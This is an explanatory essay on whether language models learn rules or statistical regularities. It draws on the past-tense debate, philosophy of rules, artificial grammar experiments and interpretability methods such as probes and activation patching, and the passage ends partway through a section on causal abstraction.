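# Whether language models learn explicit rules or implicit regularities, and what this implies for predicting their behaviour

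## How a language model learns from text, and where the question comes from

A language model is a computer program that takes a stretch of text and estimates how likely each possible continuation is. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large models of this kind. Their output mostly obeys the grammar of English and the laws of arithmetic, so people describe them as following rules. That description may or may not be true of what happens inside the model. A rule, in the strict sense, is a general statement whose output depends only on a symbolic description of the input, so it covers every input that fits the description. For example, "to form the past tense, add -ed to the verb" applies to any verb. A regularity is a pattern that holds more or less often in the data, whether or not a rule produces it. Decades before large language models existed, linguists and psychologists were already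 debating whether neural networks learn rules or regularities, using English verbs as their example.

### Predicting the next token

The program handles text in small pieces, or tokens: common words, fragments of rarer words, punctuation marks. Given "Yesterday she", it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

p(token) = exp(score of that token) ÷ sum of exp(score) over all tokens

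The model computes the scores by converting the text to numbers and combining them with its weights in a long series of multiplications and additions. Weights, also called parameters, are adjustable numbers, and a large model has billions of them. To write, the software picks a token according to the probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and repeats the computation.

Training sets the model's weights, which start at random values. The program works through text that people have written and, at each position, looks up the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The penalty for that token is the negative logarithm of the probability, and the training loss is the average penalty. Suppose the text is "Yesterday she walked home", and the model gives "she" a probability of 0.5, "walked" 0.1 and "home" 0.8. With natural logarithms, the penalties are 0.69, 2.30 and 0.22, and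 the loss is 1.07. If a change in the weights raises the probability of "walked" to 0.2 and leaves the others the same, the loss drops to 0.84. An automatic procedure calculates which direction of change in each weight would lower the loss, moves each weight a tiny step that way, and repeats this, often over trillions of tokens of text.

Engineers design the arithmetic, choose the text and define the loss, but they don't write in rules of grammar or multiplication tables. If a trained model gives "walked" a higher probability than "walk" after "Yesterday she", this is because weights with that effect gave a lower loss on sentences by people who write that way.

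This long first phase is called pretraining. Developers then train the same weights further on sample conversations and on tasks where a person or a program grades the answer. This post-training turns a predictor of web pages into a system that answers questions. Once the model is in use, its weights normally stay fixed and only the prompt, the text it responds to, changes. A model can still pick up a new pattern from the prompt alone, such as a code the user has just made up, so a regularity may be in the weights or in the prompt. Many current models also write out their reasoning before they answer. Each token a model produces is added to the text it uses to compute the next one, so later steps can use partial results it has already written. A model that works through a long multiplication line by line is doing a different computation from one that gives the product at once, even if the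 two have identical weights.

### What training leaves in the weights

A model can lower its loss on a large body of text by learning many different things. Some passages, such as software licences and famous poems, recur so often that it helps to store them word for word. It also helps to learn which words often appear together, such as "salt" and "pepper", to make a verb agree with a subject ten words back, and to memorise the capitals of countries. For sums, it helps to have some procedure, since there are far more possible sums than any model could memorise. Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks*, point out that English verbs require learning both patterns and individual facts, since "jumped" follows a pattern while "went" is a fact about one word.

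The loss is a single number that falls smoothly while the model acquires quite different skills. In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) studied the order in which these skills appear. They wrote 91 small tasks. Of these, 53 are simple, such as copying a string, turning "run" into "running" or naming a country's capital. The other 38 combine simple steps, such as giving the "-ing" form in capitals, so that "run" becomes "RUNNING". They tested openly released models from four families, with between 410 million and 13 billion weights, using copies saved at about twenty points within the first trillion tokens of pretraining. They counted a skill as present from the first copy that passed a fixed accuracy, 80 per cent in the main comparison.

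The models learned the skills in much the same order. Copying and working out whom a pronoun refers to in simple cases came first, followed by changing between capitals and small letters, changing word forms, translation, and then harder and composite tasks. Across 45 pairs of models, the rank correlation between the two orders ranged from 0.64 to 0.93 and averaged 0.81, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Some pairs had trained on very different mixtures of text. Composite skills usually appeared no earlier than their components, as happened in 54 of 76 cases. In 19 cases the composite appeared before one component, and in three it appeared before both. All three involved giving a first letter, which suggests that this supposedly elementary task was harder for the models than its designers assumed.

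Liu and colleagues also averaged each model's internal activity on each task at the point where the model begins its answer. Tasks with similar averages tended to improve at similar times, closely enough that the researchers could predict the learning curve of a composite task they had left out (mean R² between 0.68 and 0.84, depending on the model). The error was larger in every model when they predicted from the simple tasks alone, so composite tasks seem to share something that the simple tasks lack.

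However, the stable order depends on how the researchers decide when a model has learned a skill. When they used the point at which a model reached a set fraction of its own best score, the average correlation fell to about 0.5. They prefer the fixed threshold because a weak model can reach half of a poor best score without being able to do the task. That is a fair reason, but it means the finding is about when tasks become feasible, not the shape of learning in general. The models are also small by the standards of 2026.

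The study has a more basic limitation for the question of rules, because passing a threshold shows that a model can do a task but not how it does it. The word-form tasks use ordinary English words (for example, changing "child" to "children"), so a model that had stored every form would pass as easily as one that had learned to add an ending.

### The past-tense debate

Most English verbs form the past tense with "-ed", which is pronounced *t* in "sacked", *d* in "sagged" and as an extra syllable in "patted", depending on the last sound of the verb. A minority are irregular, and some of these are isolated (go, went) while others belong to families (sing, sang; ring, rang). In 1958 the psychologist Jean Berko tested children on invented words, which they could not have memorised. Children who had learned "rick" as a verb tended to say "ricked" for the past. Children also go through a phase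 of saying "comed" after months of saying "came" correctly. Both facts looked like good evidence that children acquire a rule, although no small child could state it.

In a 1986 chapter, *On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs*, Rumelhart and McClelland offered another explanation, that speech might follow a rule even though the rule isn't stated anywhere in the process that produces it. They compared this to a honeycomb, an example they borrowed from the psychologist Elizabeth Bates. A simple rule describes the honeycomb's regular cells, but the cells take that shape because balls of wax press on one another.

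They backed the idea with a small neural network. It had 460 input units and 460 output units, each standing for a run of three sound features (a vowel between two consonants of a certain type, for instance), and a weighted connection from every input to every output. The sounds of a verb switched on some of the inputs. Each output added up the weights on its connections from the active inputs and came on with a probability that rose with the total. Whenever an output differed from the correct past tense, the training procedure slightly raised or lowered the weights responsible. Rumelhart and McClelland first trained the network for ten rounds on ten very common verbs, eight of them irregular. Then they added 410 more verbs, 334 of them regular, and ran another 190 rounds. Performance on the common irregular verbs promptly fell. For about twenty rounds, forms like "gived" were stronger than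 the correct ones, and then the correct forms recovered, much as they do in children. By the end, the network made almost no errors on the 420 verbs. On 86 verbs it had not been trained on, it got over 90 per cent of the sound features right, and it produced "wept" and "clung" as well as many regular forms.

Pinker and Prince replied in 1988 with *On Language and Connectionism*, which included a recount of the test results. The network gave each candidate form a strength, and any candidate above 0.2 counted as a response. The correct form passed that mark for 60 of the 72 regular verbs in the test. But for 12 of those 60, a wrong form also passed, and for six verbs, including "jump" and "pump", no form passed. The correct form was the only response for 48 verbs, so Pinker and Prince reported a failure on the other 24, a third of the total. Both counts are accurate, but the stricter one seems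 the better test of a claim to have replaced the rule, because competent adults do not hesitate between "kid" and "kidded".

The kinds of errors the network made were more damaging than their number. It produced "membled" as the past tense of "mail", "toureder" for "tour", and something like "squakt" for "squat". Pinker and Prince attributed such errors to the network's design, which had no way to represent a verb stem independently of its sounds. Everything it learned was tied to particular sound features, so some combinations of features could give a new verb a bizarre ending or none. A rule that adds *d* to a stem avoids this problem. The same design could also learn patterns that no human language has, such as a prefix that appears whenever the word ends in a vowel. Pinker and Prince also objected to the training schedule. The network got worse at irregular verbs after the experimenters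 suddenly added many regular ones, whereas the proportion of regular verbs in speech to children stays roughly constant.

Pinker and Prince made a narrower claim than the one often attributed to them. In a reply to questions about the paper, they denied ever having said that networks of this type cannot learn the past-tense rule in principle. They accepted that a network could carry out a rule, as a computer's circuits carry out a program, but objected to the claim that networks make rules unnecessary as explanations. Prince and Pinker (1988) argued in a letter that if one widens the class of networks until it can learn anything, the networks explain nothing without the rules they happen to implement. This argument is directly relevant to language models, which are far more flexible than the 1986 network.

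Pinker and Prince instead proposed what became known as the dual-mechanism view, in which a rule produces the regular forms and memory supplies the irregular ones. The memory must be more than a list, because verbs such as *sing*, *ring* and *spring* form a family, and children sometimes extend such a pattern to a new verb and say "brang" for "brought", as *Regular and Irregular Morphological Patterns* notes. This view therefore gives similarity a role, but only in the irregular forms. In *Rules or Connections in Past-Tense Inflections*, McClelland and Patterson drew three predictions from it: children should acquire the regular ending suddenly, the ending should apply uniformly whatever a verb sounds like or means, and brain damage should be able to disable the rule without impairing the memory. The view that a single network produces both kinds of form makes the opposite prediction in each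 case.

Later work answered one objection to neural networks. In *Recurrent Neural Networks in Linguistic Theory*, Kirov and Cotterell (2018) trained a more modern network that takes in a verb sound by sound and writes out the past tense the same way. It gives each possible next sound a probability, using the formula that language models use for tokens. The network got about 99 per cent of unseen regular verbs right. It got fewer than a third of unseen irregular verbs right, but its mistakes there were all of a kind that people make, such as "throwed" for "threw". A program built to learn explicit rules got every regular verb right and every irregular one wrong, including those it had trained on. The "membled" problem was therefore specific to one early design. However, Kirov and Cotterell deliberately did not address whether their network had learned rules, and they could not tell whether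 it contained one path of computation or two.

A network does not need two separate mechanisms to learn a rule and memorise exceptions. Farné and colleagues studied an idealised problem in which most labels follow a hidden rule and the rest are random, so the network can only memorise those. A single layer of weights, which is also what Rumelhart and McClelland had, could not do both well, however the researchers tuned it. Some much larger networks could. In those, one component of the internal representation aligned with the rule and the others memorised the exceptions. The result concerns random numbers rather than English, but it shows that two kinds of behaviour do not imply two mechanisms, and it leaves room for something rule-like within a single network. Looking back on the debate after 25 years, Seidenberg and Plaut (2012) thought it unclear who had won.

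### One invented verb, three explanations

The old question arises again with large language models, which have far more weights and learn from far more text. Suppose a model is given the invented verb "to gling" in "They gling every day, and yesterday they" and continues with "glinged".

The model may have memorised the answer. Training text runs to trillions of tokens and includes misspellings, fantasy novels and linguistics papers, so a word an experimenter has just made up may not be new to the model. If "glinged" appeared in that text, the model could produce it without any knowledge of the past tense, but it should then fail when a word really is new.

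The model may instead rely on similarity to exemplars, the particular verbs in its training text. "Ping" and "wing" favour "glinged", "cling", "fling" and "sling" favour "glung", and "sing" and "ring" favour "glang". The model should then split the probability among the three forms, and the split should change depending on which verbs each new verb resembles. It should be less certain about a verb that resembles hardly anything in English, such as "to oidge".

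If the model has a rule, it classifies both "gling" and "oidge" as verbs and attaches the ending to each in the same way. It could still have a rule if it gave "glung" some probability, because on the dual-mechanism view remembered irregular verbs sometimes interfere. Uncertainty about the ending for "oidge" would be much harder to explain on that view.

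## What it means for knowledge of a rule to be explicit or implicit

Suppose a model adds "-ed" to "gling", "oidge" and every other invented verb it is given. People would say it knows the past-tense rule, and they could mean any of three things. The rule may be a fitting rule, meaning only that it correctly describes the model's output. It may be a guiding rule, meaning that something inside the model encodes it and helps produce the output. Or it may be a stated rule, meaning that the model can put it into words. People often treat evidence for one of these claims as if it settled another.

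### Fitting, guiding and stating

The philosopher W. V. Quine drew the distinction between fitting and guiding in *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory* (1970). He imagined two groups of Danish schoolboys who learn English from different grammars, one based heavily on Latin and the other streamlined and modern. The grammars allow exactly the same sentences, and the boys end up speaking alike. Both grammars fit what every boy says, because fitting requires only a true description, but each guides only the boys who learned it, because a grammar that guides speech must help cause it.

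A rule can describe behaviour accurately without guiding it. Planets orbit the Sun in very nearly the ellipses described by Kepler's first law, but nothing in a planet represents that law. Some rules also seem to guide people who cannot state them. English speakers end the plural of "cat" with an *s* sound and the plural of "dog" with a *z* sound. They choose the right sound even for words they have never heard, yet few could explain how they choose.

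Quine would not have called this guidance, because he thought a rule guides a speaker only if the speaker knows it and can state it. On his view, native speakers of English are guided by no rules of grammar except a few they learned at school. The linguist Noam Chomsky and his followers held that native speakers have one particular set of rules unconsciously in mind. A guiding rule, as defined above, is close to Chomsky's notion, which Quine doubted anyone had made clear.

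Being able to state a rule guarantees neither of the other two. A student of English can recite that verbs take "-s" after "she" and still say "she walk". In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), the philosopher Gilbert Ryle described this as the gap between knowing that something is so and knowing how to do something. Ryle was attacking the idea that acting intelligently means first consulting a rule and then applying it. A person can consult a rule well or badly, since they have to pick a relevant rule and apply it sensibly. If doing that well required consulting another rule, nobody could ever begin, so some skilled performance must happen without consulting any rule. Ryle's example is a boy who learns chess by reciting the rules, comes to obey them without thinking of them, and may eventually be unable to recite them. The argument still allows rules to guide behaviour, because a mechanism can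 carry out a rule without reading it.

### Telling equivalent rules apart

Quine questioned what evidence could support Chomsky's notion. Suppose two grammars allow the same sentences, but one divides the sentence ABC into AB and C, and the other into A and BC. Asking speakers which grammar they unconsciously use doesn't help, because linguists do not yet know what that question means. Quine accepted that other behaviour might decide the matter, such as which transformations of a sentence speakers accept. For example, speakers accept changing "she looked up the word" to "she looked the word up", but not "she looked up the chimney" to "she looked the chimney up". That is a reason to group "looked" with "up" only in the sentence about the word.

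Chomsky replied that evidence leaves room for rival theories in every science, and that linguists, like physicists, should choose the theory that best explains all the evidence. In *Quine and Chomsky*, King reports that most people think this reply succeeded but argues that it did not.

The philosopher Gareth Evans suggested a more concrete answer in 1981. He imagined a language with ten names and ten predicates, which combine to make a hundred sentences. One speaker has learned the meaning of each sentence separately. Another has learned the twenty words and a way of combining them. Both understand all hundred sentences, but if the second speaker forgets a name, they stop understanding ten sentences at once, whereas the first can forget any one sentence and still understand the rest. Two rules that fit the same behaviour can therefore differ in how the behaviour breaks down. Researchers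 can rarely run such a test on people, but they can run it on a language model by disabling part of the network and recording which outputs change together.

### The chess program that brought out its queen

The philosopher Daniel Dennett once heard the designer of a chess program criticise a rival program: "It thinks it should get its queen out early." The remark was useful to opponents, who could usually count on chasing that queen around the board. But nothing in the program amounted to an instruction to bring the queen out early. *Inexplicit Information* (Cummins, 1986) describes several ways a program could come to play like this.

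The order in which the program searches may explain why it moves its queen too early. Suppose it checks the moves of its least valuable pieces first and checks the queen's only if no other piece has a good enough move. Suppose also that it scores aggressive moves highly, which suits the middle of the game. Few aggressive moves are possible in the opening, so the program rejects the moves of its lesser pieces and moves the queen too soon.

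The program may instead bring its queen out early partly because of how its opponents play. If it uses poor tactics to control the centre of the board, good opponents will exploit them in similar ways, until only the queen can protect the program's knights. Nothing in those tactics concerns the queen, but Cummins still counted the early queen as a flaw in the program.

Cummins also considered a program that does contain the instruction "if it is early in the game, deploy the queen". He argued that even this program does not believe that it should bring the queen out. It carries out the instruction, but cannot use it as a premise in reasoning or revise it in light of evidence. It could do both with a rule stored in its memory as information.

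All these programs might play alike against strong opponents, so a record of those games would not distinguish them, but they would behave differently in new conditions. The program with poor tactics might hold its queen back against beginners, who don't know how to exploit poor tactics. Reducing the score for aggression would stop the program with the unlucky search order from bringing its queen out early, but would make no difference to the one with the instruction. "It brings its queen out early" is a fitting rule for all of them, but its reliability depends on what produces the behaviour.

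Cummins compared carrying out an instruction to a rubber band stretching when pulled, since neither requires a representation of the rule. But a programmer can delete the queen instruction without changing the rest of the program's play, whereas a rubber band has no separate part that makes it stretch. This difference matters because, if a rule guides a system, there should be something in the system that one can change to alter the behaviour the rule covers and little else.

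### Quus

The chess example concerns different causes of the same behaviour. Saul Kripke, in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), asked whether past behaviour even settles which rule fits. Suppose someone who has never added a number as large as 57 now adds 68 and 57 and answers 125. A sceptic proposes that by "plus" this person has always meant another function, "quus":

x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57

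x quus y = 5, otherwise

Every sum the person has ever done fits both functions. If the person meant quus, the answer should have been 5. The sceptic accepts the arithmetic but asks what fact about the person makes it true that they meant plus. Saying that they learned to add by counting does not help, because the sceptic can reinterpret "counting" in the same way. The answers they would give if asked do not settle the question either, because people make mistakes, and some numbers are too long for anyone to add in a lifetime.

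Kripke's puzzle combines a problem about prediction with one about correctness. The prediction problem is that any finite set of results fits infinitely many functions. There are about 10⁴⁰ pairs of twenty-digit numbers, so nobody can test a language model on more than a tiny fraction of them. We dismiss the idea that a person is computing quus because quus is needlessly complicated and there is nothing special about 57. We should be less confident that a trained network has learned addition. Long sums are rare in ordinary text, so it would not be surprising if a model added short numbers correctly but failed beyond a certain length.

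The problem about correctness is whether an unexpected answer is a mistake or a correct result of some other rule. For example, a circuit that adds two numbers but keeps only eight binary digits of the result is right for every sum up to 255. Given 200 and 100, it outputs 44, because it drops the ninth digit, which is worth 256. This can be described as addition with an overflow error or as a correct computation of a different function, addition modulo 256. Kripke observed that what counts as a malfunction in a machine depends on what its designer intended. Nobody designed the procedure by which a language model adds, so there may be no answer to which function it is "really" computing. But anyone who understood the circuit's wiring could have predicted 44 without deciding which description is right, and the same should be true of a language model whose mechanism researchers understand.

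### What people learn from an invented grammar

Psychologists usually use "implicit" differently, to describe knowledge that people pick up without trying to and cannot report. The term "implicit learning" dates from a 1967 paper by Arthur Reber. Reber, Batterink and colleagues recount in *Implicit Learning* that the grammars Chomsky and others had proposed for human languages looked almost too complicated to learn, and that Arthur Reber wanted to study in the laboratory how people might learn one.

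Reber invented a small grammar, drawn as points joined by arrows with a letter on each arrow. Any path from the start to an exit spells a grammatical string, such as TPTS or VXVPS. Participants memorised some of these strings without knowing that they followed rules. They then learned that there were rules, but not what the rules were, and judged whether new strings obeyed them. Half of the new strings did, and the participants were right 78.9 per cent of the time. People in experiments of this kind generally cannot describe the grammar, and Reber concluded that they had unconsciously formed a representation of its structure, which guided their judgements as a rule they could not state.

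The conclusion does not follow, because something simpler than the grammar might produce the same judgements. Perruchet and Pacteau (1990), in *Synthetic Grammar Learning*, suggested that participants mainly remember which pairs of letters they have seen. They had 59 students study twenty whole strings from a similar grammar, while 30 others saw only the separate pairs of letters that made up the strings, and so could not learn any longer pattern. Both groups then judged the same hundred test items, and the whole-string group did slightly better. But 16 of the items began with an illegal letter, which could not be detected from pairs alone. On the other 84, the whole-string group was right 59.3 per cent of the time and the pairs group 61.0 per cent, a difference well within chance.

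In another experiment, all the students studied whole strings, and the test included two types of ungrammatical string. Some contained a pair that the grammar never allows, such as MX in MXVT. Others, such as VRXV, contained only legal pairs, but one was in the wrong place. Perruchet and Pacteau took the percentage of ungrammatical strings that a student rejected and subtracted the percentage of grammatical strings that the student rejected, so that guessing would give zero. The average score was 19.6 for strings with an illegal pair and only 7.0 for strings with a misplaced one. Students who had studied random strings scored about zero on both. The students had therefore learned a little about position, mostly at the beginning of the string, but someone who had learned the grammar would have rejected both types equally often.

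Perruchet and Pacteau also found that the knowledge was less hidden than Reber had supposed. They showed a further group of students all 25 possible pairs and asked which they had seen. From the answers, they calculated how each student would score by rejecting every string that contained an unrecognised pair. On the first experiment's test, the calculated average was 18.9, and the actual average had been 17.2. The calculation was somewhat flexible, because Perruchet and Pacteau adjusted what counted as "unrecognised" for students who would otherwise have rejected too few strings. They also acknowledged that recognising a pair may rest on a vague feeling of familiarity. Still, earlier researchers had asked people to describe a grammar that they probably had not learned, and inferred from their failure to do so that the knowledge was unconscious.

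Each remembered pair is a heuristic that gives the right answer for some strings and not others. Reber's test could not distinguish knowledge of pairs from knowledge of the grammar because grammatical strings mostly contain familiar pairs. When Johnstone and Shanks (2001) varied familiarity and grammaticality independently, participants accepted strings with familiar pairs whether or not they were grammatical. Reber eventually also described what people learn in these experiments as an ordered set of pairs and larger chunks.

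The best remaining evidence that people learn something more abstract comes from experiments that change the letters. In 1969 Reber found that people who had memorised strings from one grammar kept their advantage when the same grammar used entirely new letters, and lost it when the grammar changed but the letters stayed. Remembering letter pairs would not help with new letters, but remembering a pattern of repetitions could. Someone who remembers DBCCCA may notice that PJRRRT has the same form without knowing the grammar. Redington and Chater (1996), in *Transfer in Artificial Grammar Learning*, concluded that even reliable transfer to new letters does not imply abstract knowledge of the grammar. Perruchet and Pacteau, in *Implicit acquisition of abstract knowledge about artificial grammar*, a 1991 reply to their critics, accepted that some real abstraction may occur in these tasks. But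 it may occur during the test, when participants are deliberately looking for a pattern, so it need not be unconscious.

Research on memory loss is better evidence that some of the knowledge is unconscious. In *Intact Artificial Grammar Learning in Amnesia* (1992), thirteen patients with amnesia classified new strings as well as fourteen healthy people did, although they were worse at recognising the strings they had studied. Their judgements apparently did not depend on conscious memory of the examples. The judgements could still have depended on letter pairs, so the result is compatible with Perruchet and Pacteau's account of what people learn and counts only against the claim that people must be aware of it. The issue is harder to settle for healthy people. Reber and colleagues point out that showing that learning is implicit requires proving a complete absence of awareness, which is practically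 impossible.

The scores are also hard to interpret, because people with no training don't always get half the answers right. Rolf Reber and Perruchet, in *The use of control groups in artificial grammar learning*, found that untrained groups in sixteen experiments scored anywhere from 45 to 60 per cent, since some strings look more regular than others. A score of 60 per cent may therefore show no learning, and Perruchet and Pacteau's comparison of whole strings with pairs would be weak without their other experiment, which included untrained students. The same caution applies to language models, which may be more likely to give certain answers before they have learned anything about the task.

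### Degrees of explicitness

In a 1999 article, the psychologists Zoltan Dienes and Josef Perner proposed a scale of explicitness, whereas these disputes treat knowledge as either implicit or explicit. *The metacognitive implications of the implicit-explicit distinction*, also by Dienes and Perner, uses the scale to connect explicitness with consciousness. The thought "I know that this string is grammatical" involves a property (grammatical), a thing that has it (this string), the assumption that this is a fact rather than a supposition, an attitude (knowing) and someone who has the attitude (I). A part is explicit if the person has an internal state whose function is to indicate that part, and implicit if the knowledge depends on it but no such state exists.

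A participant might have a state that registers only "grammatical", so that some strings just feel right. Another might represent that a particular string is grammatical without representing that they know it. On this account, knowledge is conscious only if nearly every part of it is explicit. Researchers can therefore test separately whether each part is explicit.

Experimenters can test whether people's knowledge is explicit by asking how confident they are. *Unconscious knowledge*, a survey, cites an experiment in which people who said they were literally guessing classified 65 per cent of strings correctly, and in which confidence bore no clear relation to accuracy. These people had knowledge but did not know that they had it. The evidence is thin, since it comes from ten people whose scores varied widely, and 65 per cent would be unremarkable if untrained people could score 60 on the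 same strings. But the method is good, and researchers can also use it on language models by comparing the accuracy of a model's answers with the confidence it reports.

Jiménez and Cleeremans (1999) objected that this scheme gives implicit knowledge no causal role, because Dienes and Perner attribute any effect on behaviour to a representation just explicit enough to account for it. The objection is serious if implicit knowledge is supposed to be a cause in its own right. Dennett's chess program suggests why it might be. The program's search order and scoring system together made the queen come out early, though neither had the function of indicating anything about queens.

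### Rules as approximations

The psychologists who argued over Reber's experiments disagreed about whether people learn rules, pairs or whole examples, but they mostly agreed that the right explanation would mention letters and strings. Smolensky (1988), in *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, argued that no description in such familiar terms is exactly right. Connectionism is the attempt to explain the mind with neural networks like Rumelhart and McClelland's. The precise laws of such a network concern numbers, such as how active each unit is and how strongly it affects the others. The units stand for finer features than the concepts people use to describe the task. In his view, rules stated in those concepts approximate what the network does, much as Newton's mechanics approximates quantum mechanics.

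Smolensky described a network that answers questions about a simple electrical circuit, such as what happens to the current if one resistance goes up. Nobody had written Ohm's law into it. Its connections contained many soft constraints, which favoured certain combinations of changes but could override one another. The network settled into whichever state satisfied them best. Given a consistent question and unlimited time, it would answer as if it were following Ohm's law. Given too little time or a contradictory question, it would still produce an answer that satisfied most of the constraints, where a program that applied the law strictly might produce none. The law describes what the network can do under ideal conditions, and its actual performance departs from the law by degrees.

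A defender of rules can accept all this and reply that an approximation that predicts well is a sufficient explanation. Engineers use Newton's mechanics to explain why a bridge stands, and a quantum description of every atom in the bridge would not improve the explanation. Dennett defended a similar position in "Real Patterns" (1991), where he argued that a pattern is real if it allows a description much shorter than a list of every detail, even if the short description gets some details wrong. Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn went further in 1988 and argued that a network could have the systematicity of human thought only by implementing rules.

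The comparison with Newton favours rules less than it seems to. Engineers can rely on Newton's laws because physicists know where they stop working, partly from having more exact theories. A rule that approximates a network's behaviour comes with no such known limits. "Add -ed" described much of what Rumelhart and McClelland's network did with new regular verbs, but no one could have predicted from it that "mail" would become "membled". The rule may be enough to explain verbs like those already tested, but predicting what happens with unusual verbs requires either further tests or some knowledge of the finer process. Smolensky did not want to discard rules either, and *On the proper treatment of connectionism* presents the two kinds of description as complementary.

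Applied to a language model and the rule "to form the past tense, add -ed", the different claims call for different evidence:

| Claim | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| The rule fits the model's behaviour | The model adds the ending to invented verbs of every kind, including ones unlike any English verb | Errors on particular kinds of verb, such as very long ones |
| The rule guides the model | Changing one internal component alters the ending on all regular verbs and little else | Separate components handle separate groups of verbs |
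| The model can state the rule | It gives the rule in words when someone asks | It gives no rule or a wrong one |
| The model has the rule but cannot report it | Evidence that the rule guides it, together with failure to report the rule under several ways of asking | Correct reports once the question is specific enough |
| The regularity is a side effect, like the early queen | It disappears when the setting or some unrelated component changes | One component produces it in every setting |
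| The rule approximates a finer process | Errors increase gradually as verbs become more unusual | The model treats familiar and unusual verbs exactly alike |

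## How to test whether a model has learned a rule

Researchers can test whether a rule fits a model's behaviour by choosing inputs and looking at the outputs. To test whether the rule guides the model, they also have to measure or alter the computation that produces those outputs. The available methods range roughly from weak evidence to strong, and each can produce false positives in a different way.

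### Minimal pairs

A minimal pair is two sentences that differ in one respect, so that one obeys a rule and the other breaks it, such as "The label on the bottles is torn" and "The label on the bottles are torn". An experimenter gives the model "The label on the bottles" and compares the probabilities of "is" and "are". If the alternatives have several tokens, the experimenter adds up the log probabilities of each one's tokens, often dividing by the number of tokens so that the longer alternative isn't at a disadvantage. The comparison shows a preference even when a third continuation is more probable than either.

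If the model prefers the correct sentence in nearly all of a large set of pairs, the agreement rule fits its preferences on sentences of that kind, but a heuristic may fit them too. On "The label on the bottle", a model could pass by matching the verb to the nearest noun. Changing "bottle" to "bottles" makes that heuristic fail, but a model that always assigns "is" a higher probability than "are" would still pass. The experimenter therefore needs to test all four combinations of "label" or "labels" with "bottle" or "bottles". A model that passes on all four could still be matching the verb to the first noun, a heuristic that gives the wrong verb after "Near the bottles, the label". Each new type of sentence rules out only the heuristics that somebody has thought of.

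### Nonce words and held-out combinations

Another weakness of tests with ordinary words is that the model may have seen the same combinations in training. Made-up words such as "gling" and "oidge" avoid this, provided they really are new. Researchers can also use familiar words in combinations held out of training. For example, a researcher who trains a small model can remove every sentence in which "labels" is the subject of a verb, then check whether the model still prefers "are" after "the labels". A model with systematicity should, because it can combine what it learned separately about "labels" and about other plural subjects. Outsiders cannot edit a commercial model's training text, so they use tasks with far more possible inputs than any text could contain.

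Success on new cases shows that a model generalises but not how. Kirov and Cotterell's model succeeded on new regular verbs, but a system that compares new verbs with remembered ones would also add "-ed" to most of them. The most informative test items are those for which the rule and the closest remembered examples favour different answers. Researchers can identify these items by fitting a rule-based model and a similarity-based model to the same training data and comparing their predictions.

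Failure is also ambiguous, because a model may have learned the rule and still not apply it. For example, the tokenizer may split an invented word into tokens that rarely occur together. If the model then doesn't treat the word as a verb, it won't apply a rule about verbs.

### Surrogate models

A surrogate model is a simple formula that predicts a language model's outputs. Researchers turn each rival explanation into a formula with its own input variables, fit the formulas to some of the language model's outputs and compare how well they predict the rest. The usual score is R², the share of the variation in the outputs that a formula accounts for. A score of 1 means perfect prediction, 0 means no better than always guessing the average, and a negative score means worse than that.

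The surrogate has to predict the model's answers, right or wrong, so the model's mistakes count as evidence. If a model is right 95 per cent of the time, the correct rule and many heuristics will all describe it fairly well, but a good surrogate should also predict which 5 per cent it gets wrong.

A good score shows only that one formula predicts the model's behaviour better than the other formulas tried. The best explanation may not be among them, and a formula can score badly because it combines the right variables in the wrong way. A formula can also fit perfectly without describing the mechanism, just as Kepler's ellipses describe the planets' orbits without explaining what causes them.

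### Probes and control tasks

At each layer of a language model, the activity for a token is a list of numbers. A probe is a small, separate model that researchers train to predict a property from that list, such as whether the subject of the sentence is plural. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. If it predicts the property correctly on new sentences, the activity contains information about the property in a form that a weighted sum can extract.

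A probe may learn the property itself rather than detect it in the language model. In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks to detect this. The experimenter gives every word a random label and trains the same kind of probe to predict those labels. The language model can't have learned them, so if the probe succeeds on new sentences, it must have memorised which label goes with which word. A probe that scores 97 per cent on the real property and 92 per cent on the random labels is therefore weak evidence about the language model. A control score of 40 per cent would make the evidence much stronger.

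Even with control tasks, researchers disagreed about how powerful a probe should be. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) recount in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that some limited what a probe could memorise, while others measured the trade-off between its complexity and its accuracy. The choice of probe depends on how researchers think networks encode information, which is part of what probes were meant to reveal.

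The other danger is that a probe finds information the model doesn't use. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes an extreme case, a copy of a language model with one added neuron. The neuron's value is −1 if the subject of the sentence is masculine and +1 if it is feminine, and it has no outgoing connections. A probe would read gender from it perfectly and would pass any control task, but the neuron has no effect on anything the model writes.

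### Causal interventions

To show that a model uses a piece of information, researchers have to change that information and see what happens to the output. They can set a neuron to zero, replace part of the computation with a simpler formula, or copy in values from a different run of the model (activation patching). *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) treats all three as varieties of one operation.

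Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026), in *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs*, give a simple example with GPT-NeoX-20B, a model from 2022. They ran it on a base prompt such as "Please calculate 78 + 62 =" and on a source prompt that differed in one element, such as "78 - 62". At the last token of the base prompt, they replaced the output of one attention module (a component that moves information between positions in the text) with its output on the source prompt, then let the run continue. When the prompts differed only in the operator, making this replacement at layer 14 reduced the probability of the correct sum by more than 30 per cent. The module must therefore have carried information about the operator that affected the answer, but the experiment doesn't show how later layers used that information.

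Causal abstraction extends this idea to whole algorithms. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) illustrates it with a circuit that has four binary inputs. One gate checks whether the first two inputs match, another checks the last two, and a final gate outputs 1 if those two results agree. The paper also describes a small neural network that computes the same function. In its first hidden layer, one pair of neurons has equal values exactly when the first two inputs match, and another pair does the same for the last two.

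Suppose the inputs are 1, 0, 1, 1. The first two differ and the last two match, so the circuit outputs 0. Now copy the values of the first pair of neurons from a run in which the first two inputs matched. In the circuit, this corresponds to changing the first gate's result to "match", so the output should become 1, and in the network it does. The general condition is

τ(network's state after change *i*) = algorithm's state after the matching change ω(*i*)

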